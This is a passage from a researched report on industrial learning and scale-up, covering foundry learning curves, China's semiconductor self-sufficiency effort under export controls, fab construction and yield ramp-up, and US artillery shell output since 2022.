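| Also other countries' output | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

Taiwan and Japan were early producers of 90-nanometre chips, and their prices started high and fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. That slow fall suggests little learning if a model counts only China's own output. Including foreign output makes it possible to explain the low starting price by what China had learned from others. Subsidies for new Chinese production could also have lowered that price. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule that out, but they found similar patterns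 in other countries that entered late.

The model also supports Chang's approach to pricing. If TSMC and other Taiwanese foundries had ignored the value of future learning, their prices would typically have been about 9% higher, the largest difference for any country in the study.

An invented example shows how much foreign experience could matter to a newcomer. Suppose an established foundry has made 100,000 wafers of some generation and foundries in other countries have made a million. A newcomer in another country makes its first 10,000. If it can learn from everyone else, the formula puts its cost per wafer about 15% above the established foundry's. If it can learn only from its own output, its cost is more than three times as high. (This ignores other generations, and it stretches the formula well beyond what the data can support.)

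Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the knowledge passes between foundries through licences, engineers who change jobs, fabless customers, and toolmakers such as ASML, but the survey cannot confirm this. Companies and governments can close most of these channels. The data end in 2019, before the United States imposed its broadest restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

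## China's effort to build its own chip supply chain

South Korea and Taiwan caught up in chips while buying most of their machines abroad. China could mostly do the same until about 2019. Since then the United States and its allies have cut off one kind of equipment after another, and China has been trying to replace a whole supply chain at once, from design software to mirrors. It has a lot of money, many engineers and foreign products to study. By late 2026 its best chips were about as dense as some that TSMC made in 2020, but it still relied on foreign lithography machines to print them.

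### Money, targets and export controls

In 2014, before the export controls began, the Chinese government set up a national investment fund for chips, known as the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $100 billion in all. Local governments and chip companies have spent a lot more, but there is no reliable public total.

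Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, is usually read as aiming for China to make 40% of the chips it used by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that China made about 16% in 2020, and that companies headquartered in China made only about 6%. China also missed the 2025 target, though estimates of the shortfall vary with what they count.

In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). In 2019 Washington barred American firms from supplying the electronics company Huawei without a licence. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until late 2020. In 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and Dutch rules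 now also restrict some of the older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. HBM is the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. Chinese firms had expected the rule, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks in the last months before it took effect. Huawei also obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. These purchases make China's AI chip output in 2024 and 2025 a poor guide to what its own factories could do.

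### How far behind each layer is

The table gives rough lags, measured where possible from when a leading foreign producer first produced something to when China first produced something comparable.

| Layer | Chinese position in late 2026 | Rough lag |
|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | As dense as TSMC's "6 nm" chips | 5 years |
| AI chips | Huawei's best does about half the arithmetic of a 2022 Nvidia chip | 3–4 years |
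| Ordinary working memory (DRAM) | Mass production | more than 3 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Small quantities, low yield | at least 2½ years |
| Flash memory | Among the first to pass 200 layers, in 2022 | small |
| Immersion DUV lithography | About five machines planned for 2026 | about 20 years |
| EUV lithography | A prototype that has produced light | 9–11 years, if China meets its target dates |

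There is no agreed way to put the lag in years for etching and deposition tools, optics, resists or design software.

Finished Chinese chips are a few years behind the leaders, while Chinese machines for printing chips are one or two decades behind. This difference would make sense if the chipmakers started with imported machines and the toolmakers started with little. The lags don't show how long catching up will take, because a follower can move faster than the leader did. Samsung closed a four-year lag in memory chips in about nine years, although it could buy its tools.

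### Finer patterns from older machines

The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and are called immersion machines because they put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. In one exposure they can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. The finest wires in the chips of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, are 32.5 nanometres apart.

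SMIC closes the gap with *multi-patterning*. In one version, the factory prints temporary ridges 128 nanometres apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges. It then removes the ridges. Two thin walls remain where each ridge stood, so the walls are 64 nanometres apart on average. Repeating the process with the walls as the new ridges gives lines 32 nanometres apart.

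*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) infers this fourfold method from cross-sections of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes with N+3, its third version of 7 nm. The paper reports a measured density of about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6 process. Tom's Hardware calls SMIC's density an indisputable achievement because N6 uses EUV light for several layers.

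Repeated patterning makes the process longer and leaves less room for error. Every extra round adds steps and often another mask, each layer has to line up with the ones below it, and a machine that exposes the same layer several times finishes fewer wafers a day. Density is also a poor measure of how well the chip works. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster than Huawei's main core at whole-number arithmetic and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for Huawei's, so it does over five times as much work per watt. Some of that difference comes from Apple's design and some from TSMC's newer process.

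TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, though some reports have described it as a 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could match the density of TSMC's 2020 5 nm process with one more generation of DUV. A further generation might come close to one version of Intel's latest process, but only by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. They expect each step to be slower and more expensive than the last.

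Huawei's alternative is to stack one layer of logic on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It says its first stacked phone chip, introduced in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same footprint and uses 41% less power. Its AI chips are not due to use the method until 2030. Stacking suits China partly because export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond chips together. Besi, a Dutch company that sells these machines, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

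Huawei also says its newest phone chip contains nothing made in the United States (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). But a chip with no American components can still be made with foreign machines. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged that China still relies on DUV lithography (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture*).

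### Yields and volumes

SMIC does not publish the yield of its advanced chips, and outside figures are mostly guesses. In *Huawei, the leader in Chinese semiconductor development*, Nenni reposted a 2025 Korean press report that put the expected yield of an upcoming 5 nm process at about 30% and its price at perhaps 50% above TSMC's.

Yield matters more for AI chips than for phone chips because they are bigger. If faults fall at random on the wafer, the share of good chips is

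yield = *e*^(−*DA*)

where *D* is the number of faults per unit of area and *A* is the area of the chip. Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's phone chips, at 137 square millimetres, work. The same density of faults would leave only 12% of chips working at 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size a machine can print. Huawei's AI chip of 2025 had two pieces of logic of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them from TSMC. For its successor, made largely by SMIC, Huawei cut them to about 400. By the formula, that would raise the yield of each piece from 18% to 35%.

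Estimates of volume also disagree. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, puts China's output of such chips at under 20,000 wafers, apparently per month. The difference between capacity and output seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

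The two also imply very different growth rates. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that capacity doubles about every 29 months. Nikkei's sources say China wants to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, which would require doubling capacity every five to ten months. Some mention a further 500,000 by 2030. For comparison, TSMC processes around 1.3 million wafers a month, including those made on older processes, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

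Demand is well ahead of supply. In July 2026, fifteen Chinese designers of AI chips were competing for SMIC's 7 nm lines (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Ahmad and Wagner write that the government has told SMIC to license its two newest processes to a rival, Hua Hong, which SMIC would not have chosen to do. Hua Hong reportedly expects to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Like the wartime pooling of rubber patents, this licensing gets more factories running but may give SMIC less reason to improve its process.

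### Memory

CXMT is China's main maker of DRAM. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some of Huawei's 2025 phones and Samsung memory in others. The CXMT memory was about one generation older than Samsung's, which had been in volume production since 2022. In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production of its next generation, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. YMTC, which makes flash memory, has stayed much closer to its foreign rivals than CXMT has. Both CXMT and YMTC had a record year in 2026.

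High-bandwidth memory is harder to make because many DRAM chips have to be stacked and connected through tiny vertical holes. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, which SK hynix put into mass production in early 2024. CXMT's yield is 20–30%, against roughly 70% at SK hynix, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production*. A normal commercial producer would probably wait for a better yield. Hess (2026) says CXMT went ahead because China is short of memory (*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*).

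*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without saying who made it.

Epoch AI uses these estimates of CXMT's wafer capacity for HBM, which come from SemiAnalysis:

| End of year | Wafers a month | Yearly multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – | – |
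| 2026 | 30,000 | 6 | about 5 months |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 1.8 | about 14 months |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 1.8 | about 14 months |

Growth slows once the base is larger, as it did for wartime aircraft and rubber, though the figures after 2026 are forecasts. The number of usable chips could grow faster than the number of wafers if yields improve.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Only about 240,000 of these would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half would use slower memory, and the rest would use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Together, the 1.5 million chips would provide less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia will ship.

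Epoch AI also breaks down the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028 the HBM gap falls to 11 times as CXMT expands, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times as Nvidia's chips improve, so the total gap is still about 100 times. The gap in HBM, the scarcest input, shrinks nearly sevenfold, but the total gap only halves because Huawei's weaker logic chips then matter more.

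### Tools, materials and design software

China's toolmakers are strongest in etching, which removes material from the wafer, and deposition, which adds it. AMEC of Shanghai has sold etching machines to TSMC for years, and Naura, a Beijing company that makes a wide range of tools, showed a machine for bonding chips in March 2026. But American and Japanese companies are still the main suppliers of equipment for the vertical holes in HBM, and export controls cover much of that equipment.

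Lithography has been the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. According to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, was starting to produce immersion DUV machines in July 2026. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML first shipped immersion machines in the mid-2000s. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafer runs. Potkin's source expected further testing and said the machine was far from matching ASML's.

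*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that even this machine uses lenses from the German firm Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Huawei has taken on coordinating the suppliers and getting their machines into factories. An analyst at Bernstein compared this to project management, because a prototype is of little use until thousands of suppliers and customers work together.

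Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive resists that coat the wafer, especially the most advanced kinds. China can develop an EUV resist in a laboratory, but it cannot show that the resist works in production until it has an EUV machine. Part of the resist work therefore has to wait for the machine and adds to the total time, however many chemists China assigns to it.

Design software is further along. The United States restricted software for designing the most advanced chips in 2022, and in 2025 it briefly restricted design software much more widely before lifting the ban in a trade deal. Huawei stayed cut off throughout but still released several generations of phone chips designed with software developed in China. But Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of basic circuit blocks in the Kirin 9030, while TSMC offers designers of N6 chips a dense set and a fast one. They think this reflects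 both the smaller number of customers and the limits of the software.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and the Chinese government did not comment. Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing EUV machines (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026), but the prototype's performance is still secret.

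Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. China had started recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019, offering signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). At least some recruits worked under false names. Reuters' sources thought the project would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, which fits the Gillis' argument that the hardest knowledge to copy is in people's heads.

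The project also builds practical knowledge from scratch. About 100 recent graduates take apart components of EUV and DUV machines and put them back together while a camera over each desk records them. They get a bonus when they succeed.

Many of the parts came from older ASML machines, from second-hand markets and through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. Some came from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, despite export restrictions. Soviet agents had bought tyres for the Tu-4 in much the same way. Salvaged parts can be enough for a prototype but not for a production line that needs dozens of identical machines, so a good deal of the supply chain for making those machines does not exist yet.

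ASML's EUV machine is about as big as a school bus. The Chinese team tried to match that size and failed, then made their prototype many times larger to get more power. It now nearly fills a factory floor. Its greatest weakness is the optics. Zeiss takes months to produce the mirrors for an EUV machine, and China has no supplier of the same quality. A research institute in Changchun got the light through the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

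The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 and took until 2019 to get to commercial chips. Meeting the 2030 date would mean going from prototype to working chips in about five years, though a few working chips are much less than a commercial product.

The main public news since then is a light source from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that it produces just over 15 watts and that, by the company's count, 90% of its components are Chinese. ASML needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use its machines in volume. Langdao Silex expects to bring its source to market in three to five years, and the source is only one part of the machine.

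*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that specialists in South Korea doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Another said state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Neither motive explains the Shenzhen machine, because China tried to keep it secret.

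The two forecasts could both be right, because the 2030 forecast is for working chips and the forecast of more than a decade is for a machine that chipmakers would want to buy.

### Whether the controls made China faster

On one reading, the export controls backfired. IO+ (2025), a Dutch technology site, describes the blockade as a catalyst. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, argues that Western analysts underestimated how much inefficiency a state-directed economy will tolerate to reach a strategic goal. Industry observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) think the move to Chinese suppliers is now irreversible, whatever Washington does. SMIC made about 91% of its record third-quarter revenue in China.

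The controls plausibly helped Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers. While a Chinese factory could buy whatever it wanted from ASML, it had little reason to risk its yield on an unproven Chinese machine, and without customers the toolmakers could not learn what was wrong with their products. Chinese EUV research would probably have had much less money and urgency if SMIC had been able to buy ASML's EUV machines.

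The opposing case is strongest for the chips themselves. Reuters' sources said the controls had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production. In 2020 Huawei was among the first to use TSMC's 5 nm process, which produced its best phone chip that year. Its best phone chip of 2025 was made with a less dense process. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that China is still advancing but not closing the gap with the leaders. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

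These readings can both be true, since the controls seem to have held back Chinese chips while speeding up development of the Chinese tools that might eventually replace imported ones. The net effect depends on when those tools can make competitive chips in volume, which no Chinese lithography machine can do yet.

The length of China's effort also depends on the starting date. Twelve years after the Big Fund began, and after at least $100 billion in spending, China does not have an independent chip industry. But for the first five of those years, it could import most of what it needed and had little reason to replace those imports. Counting from 2019, China would take 11 years to make its first EUV chips if the 2030 date holds, even though it already had large chip factories and could hire people who had built the original EUV machine.

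## Building new factories and bringing them up to full output

China has to develop many of its chipmaking tools before it can use them. A company that can buy all its tools still has to build a factory, which takes from a few months to about five years. The company gets permits and a design, puts up the building, waits for the tools, installs them, makes a first product and raises output to the planned rate. Some of these stages can overlap, because the company can order tools long before the building is ready for them.

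### Average times for chip factories

The best statistics are for chip factories, or *fabs*. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) studied about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average they took 682 days, a little under two years, from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia. These figures leave out the time spent getting permits before construction and increasing output after production starts, so reaching planned output takes a good deal longer.

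The average time to build an American fab rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the Chinese average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. VerWey partly attributes the American slowdown to permitting rules. Factory size seems a weaker explanation, since China's 32 largest fabs took only 655 days on average. Lack of practice may matter more. The United States built 55 new fabs in the 1990s and 22 in the 2010s, while China went from 14 to 95. Foreign companies own most of China's large advanced fabs, so much of the benefit of practice may have come from experienced local builders and officials.

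Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs, also thinks experience is one of the main reasons for the difference. According to Blaschitz's figures, reported in Semiconductor Digest, going from permits and design to the first wafers takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, but took about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan. Taiwanese construction drawings contain half the detail of Western ones, because the builders do the same work every day and don't need the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* adds that American permits take a long time and that builders there do not work around the clock. The 20-month figure may make Taiwan look too fast, since VerWey's average for Taiwan in the 2010s was 21 months even without permits.

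A large fab needs 30–40 million hours of building work. At 2,000 hours per person per year, finishing in 20 months takes about 9,000 to 12,000 full-time workers. Workers then install about 2,000 tools, each with around 50 connections to power, gases, water and other services. Equipment accounts for more than 80% of the total cost, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. A company unsure of demand therefore has good reason to put up the building early and delay buying the tools.

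### Tesla in Shanghai and xAI in Memphis

Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai car factory in January 2019. Denain and Rivière count eight months from then to the first trial cars, while Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives ten months until the factory was ready for production. The often-quoted figure of 168 days seems to mean working days, or just under eight months at five days a week.

Even then, Tesla could not start selling the cars. TechNode (2019) reported that the central government approved Tesla on 17 October to make cars in China, but that the company still had to complete its manufacturing licence before it could increase production. The first buyers, who were Tesla employees, got their cars at the end of December, almost a year after groundbreaking.

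Shanghai was an easy case in some ways. The factory made the Model 3, which Tesla had already been producing in California for two years. Its production line was simpler than the American one and cost about 65% less per unit of capacity. Denain and Rivière think 6–9 months is about the best anyone could do in China, where new factories usually take 10–12 months, and that similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant can take 6–10 months, so it may save more than a year over building a new one.

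xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also saved time by starting with an existing building. It put Colossus, its first large data centre, in a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis, as Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* describes. The project took 122 days, according to Nvidia, which supplied the chips, and xAI was training a model on them 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived. xAI then doubled the data centre to around 200,000 chips in about 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*.

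Getting power is often the slowest part of such a project. Lockwood notes that xAI got a significant amount of its power from portable gas generators on the site, in a region that already exceeded national air-quality limits. The generators let xAI start before the local grid could supply all the power it needed.

A data centre has very little ramp-up, because it consists mostly of machines that other factories have already made and tested. The 122 days do not include the time to manufacture the chips or build the fabs that made them. AI companies could expand their computing power as fast as Colossus was built only while chipmakers had enough chips to deliver, and a new fab takes about ten times as long.

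### TSMC's first fab in Arizona

In May 2020, TSMC announced its first Arizona fab. It planned to begin construction in 2021 and production in 2024, with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month (TSMC (2020)). By December 2022, when the first tools arrived, more than 10,000 construction workers had helped build the site (TSMC (2022)).

TSMC then delayed production to 2025. It had struggled to find skilled workers to install the tools and was in dispute with workers over safety and management, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024) reports that the company reached an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023. Engineers began making trial wafers in April 2024.

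High-volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, which TSMC described in its annual report as earlier than scheduled. That was ahead of the revised schedule and still within the year TSMC had first announced, so the delay, which got a lot of attention, added less than a year to the original plan. Most of the four and a half years from announcement to volume production were planned from the start. About two of the four and a half years came after the first tools had arrived.

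Once the fab was running, its yields were higher than at TSMC's plants in Taiwan according to Fortune, and comparable according to the annual report. TSMC had been making chips of this family in Taiwan since 2020, so its engineers had already found most of the faults in the process. Building the fab in a new country was difficult, but the knowledge of how to run it seems to have transferred well.

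### The Model 3 and Northvolt

Tesla had much more trouble with its first Model 3 line, in California. It made the first cars in July 2017 and planned to reach 5,000 a week by the end of that year, but it made only about 2,400 in the whole last quarter. Tesla had tried to automate far more of the work than other car makers did. The robots had difficulty with soft, flexible parts, such as the fibreglass mats that went on top of the battery packs, and an elaborate conveyor system did not work properly. Musk admitted in April 2018 that so much automation had been a mistake. Tesla took out the conveyor and some of the robots, and set up an extra assembly line in a large tent, where people did more of the work.

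Tesla made 5,000 Model 3s in one week at the end of June 2018, six months later than planned. The quarterly totals in its 2019 update show how long it took to sustain that rate.

| Quarter | Model 3s made | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2018 | 53,239 | about 4,100 |
| October–December 2018 | 61,394 | about 4,700 |
| January–March 2019 | 62,975 | about 4,800 |
| April–June 2019 | 72,531 | about 5,600 |
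| July–September 2019 | 79,837 | about 6,100 |

Average output did not pass 5,000 cars a week until spring 2019, nearly two years after the first cars. Some of the slow growth that winter may have had other causes, since Tesla delivered only about 51,000 of the 63,000 cars it made in the first quarter of 2019. Still, the ramp-up took about twice as long as building the whole Shanghai factory. Specialised equipment meant to save labour slowed the start, as it had at Ford's Willow Run. More adaptable robots might have coped with the mats, but Tesla would still have had to find out which parts of its line did not work.

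Northvolt, a Swedish battery company founded by two former Tesla executives, never reached full output. Its factory at Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, made its first battery cell in December 2021. Two years later, it was still producing only a tiny fraction of the 16 gigawatt-hours a year planned for its first stage. BMW cancelled an order worth about €2 billion in 2024, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

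Northvolt had a building, tools, customers and billions of dollars in funding, but it could not make enough good cells. Before its first plant worked well, it was also planning factories in Germany and Canada and trying to produce some of its own battery materials. A more focused company might have survived, but investors eventually stop funding a failing ramp-up. A sample of completed factories leaves out the ones that ran out of money.

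### Ramp-up as learning

Chipmakers can estimate how much removing faults raises the yield, the share of chips that work, with the formula used earlier for Huawei's chips, *Y* = *e*^(−*A* × *D*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of faults per unit of area. For a large chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of those used for AI, the yield is *e*⁻⁴, or about 2%, at 0.5 faults per square centimetre. At 0.1 faults, it is *e*^(−0.8), or about 45%. The table compares this with a small chip.

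| Faults per cm² | Yield, 8 cm² chip | Yield, 1 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 95% |

About 65 of the large chips fit on a standard wafer. With the same building and tools, a fab making 20,000 wafers a month would get roughly 24,000 working chips at the highest fault rate in the table and 580,000 at 0.1 faults per square centimetre. The same drop in faults would raise the output of small chips by only half. This is one reason to start a new process with phone chips and make large AI chips on it later. Real yields for large chips are usually better than the formula predicts, because faults tend to cluster and designers can include spare circuits or switch off a damaged part of the chip.

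To reduce faults, engineers find a cause, change the process and wait for the result, which can take months. If each round of changes took three months and halved the faults, getting from 0.5 to below 0.1 would take three rounds, or nine months. Engineers save time by measuring wafers partway through and by testing several changes at once, but when one trial depends on the result of another, they have to wait. An AI might reduce the total wait if it could choose trials well enough to need fewer of them.

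Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve in chip production came from deliberate work to improve yields, not automatically from making more chips. They also found that a company loses some of what it has learned when it moves a new process to another factory, because some of that knowledge applies only where the process was developed.

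*Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, by Terwiesch and Bohn, models process improvement as a series of experiments that take up factory time, reducing output now but improving it later. For example, a hypothetical fab with a yield of 20% spends a fifth of its wafers on experiments for six months. If this raises the yield to 25%, the fab will have made slightly more working chips by the end of the year than it would have without the experiments. The choice is hard because new products sell for the highest prices early on, when experiments are also most valuable. Managers can also run the line faster, but that causes more defects.

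Improving the process during a ramp-up can even make things worse for a while. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, distinguish between learning to carry out a process well and changing the process itself. In simplified form, their model of a factory's knowledge is

*knowledge* = *starting knowledge* + *a* × *learning effort* − *b* × *process change*

where *a* is how quickly the factory learns and *b* is how much each change disrupts what people already know. Knowledge raises the yield, while process changes lower the cost that the factory could eventually reach. Terwiesch and Xu show that it can be best to put off changes even if making them costs nothing. This is most likely when a factory starts with little knowledge, learning is difficult, demand is growing quickly and the product will soon be obsolete.

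Intel adopted an extreme version of this policy, called Copy Exactly, around 1991. It gave each new factory the same tools and settings as the one where it had developed the process, and postponed changes until yields were high. Yields had fallen when Intel moved production to a new factory with the last process it transferred in the old way. When it transferred a later process under Copy Exactly, yields kept rising from the level the development factory had reached. Two processes are weak evidence, though, and many competitors still preferred to make changes during the ramp-up. The policy also left Intel with some of the oldest equipment in the business, according to one toolmaker's marketing director.

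The same trade-off would apply to an AI that could think of a better process every week. If each change made some of the factory's experience obsolete, the AI would do better to save most of its ideas until after the ramp-up, or to try them in a separate factory.

### Whether the next factory goes faster

TSMC's later Arizona fabs should be a good test of whether experience speeds up the work, because the company is building them on the same site. The dates come from TSMC's announcements, Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

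| Stage | First fab | Second fab | Third fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | 2021 | by December 2022 | by April 2025 |
| First tools arrive | December 2022 | late 2026 (planned) | September 2027 (planned) |
| Volume production | late 2024 | second half of 2027 (planned) | by end of decade (planned) |
| Tools to volume production | about 2 years | about 1 year | up to about 3 years |

The second fab will take longer overall than the first. TSMC originally expected it to start production in 2026, so it is at least six months late. But nearly four years of its schedule come before the first tools arrive, and TSMC finished the structure in 2025. It has presumably spent some of the time since then fitting out the building. It may also have chosen to wait before buying tools, to see how the first fab did and how much demand there was for American chips.

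At the second fab, the stage from first tools to volume production is due to take about half as long as it did at the first. TSMC's experience in Arizona should help most at this stage, because it now has local workers who have installed and run such tools. The plan is not especially ambitious. Qualifying the production lines and ramping them up can take up to a year once the tools are in, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). TSMC has also been making 3 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2022, so the second fab will copy a process that is almost five years old.

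TSMC's first fab in Japan, at Kumamoto, suggests that location can matter as much as experience. Construction began there in spring 2022, about a year after it began in Arizona, but both fabs reached volume production in late 2024. Kumamoto makes older kinds of chips, which probably made the fab easier to start up.

Tesla's later factories show a similar mixture. While building its Shanghai factory, Tesla was preparing a production line in California for a new car, the Model Y. It used lessons from the Shanghai design and expected to spend about half as much per unit of capacity as it had on the original Model 3 line. The Model Y launched ahead of schedule.

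Tesla's next two factories took longer than the one in Shanghai. Tesla said in 2019 that its European factory would start production in 2021. The plant, near Berlin, got its final environmental permit and delivered its first cars in March 2022, about two years after workers began clearing the site. The Texas factory broke ground in July 2020 and officially opened in April 2022. Tesla knew more about building car factories than it had in 2019, but it no longer had the officials, builders and suppliers it had worked with in Shanghai. Both plants also introduced new production methods, which would have slowed them down anyway.

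xAI's second site in Memphis took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with the four months it took to build Colossus. The two projects differ in size and in what xAI had to build, so this is weak evidence that it slowed down. Similar projects by other companies took around 15 months, according to Bisnow, so xAI kept most of its lead.

A company can also expand faster by building several factories at once. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, before the second had made any chips for sale. It plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, but has not said when the fifth fab will start production. If a fab takes four years to build and TSMC starts one every year, the first will open after four years and another will open each year after that. Starting two a year would double the rate of openings if TSMC could find enough builders, tools and engineers, but the first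 two would still take four years.

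## Artillery shells and drones since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created urgent demand for 155-millimetre artillery shells, a type that dates from the Second World War, and for small attack drones. American shell output rose from about 14,000 a month to 36,000 in four years, while Ukraine's drone output went from a few thousand a year to millions. The drone is the more modern product, so technical sophistication can't explain the difference. Most drone parts were already mass-produced, mainly in China. Shells needed specialised plants, and Western countries had closed many of those or let them run down.

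### American shell production

A complete round needs a steel body, an explosive filling and propellant to fire it from the gun. One factory forges and machines the body, and another pours melted explosive into it. Other companies make the propellant, according to a supplier map from the industry association NDIA. The Army allows four propellant charges per shell.

| Date | American output per month |
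|---|---|
| Mid-2010s | under 3,000 |
| February 2022 | about 14,000 |
| 2023 | about 28,000 |
| Mid-2024 | 36,000 |
| Mid-2025 | 40,000 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 |

Output doubled about every 21 months until mid-2024 and then stopped growing, so the doubling time over the whole four years was about three years. Output fell slightly at the end of the period, but this may only reflect a change in what officials counted.

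The Army's main target was to make 100,000 rounds a month by October 2025. In June 2025, its armaments chief expected to reach that rate only a few months late and to make more than a million shells in 2026, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). In July, the Army moved the date to spring 2026, according to Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025). The Pentagon's inspector general found that output in March 2026 was 36% of the target.

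Army Times (2026) reports that the inspector general named shell bodies as the limiting factor. The plant figures come from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

| Plant making shell bodies | Planned per month | Made in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
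| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

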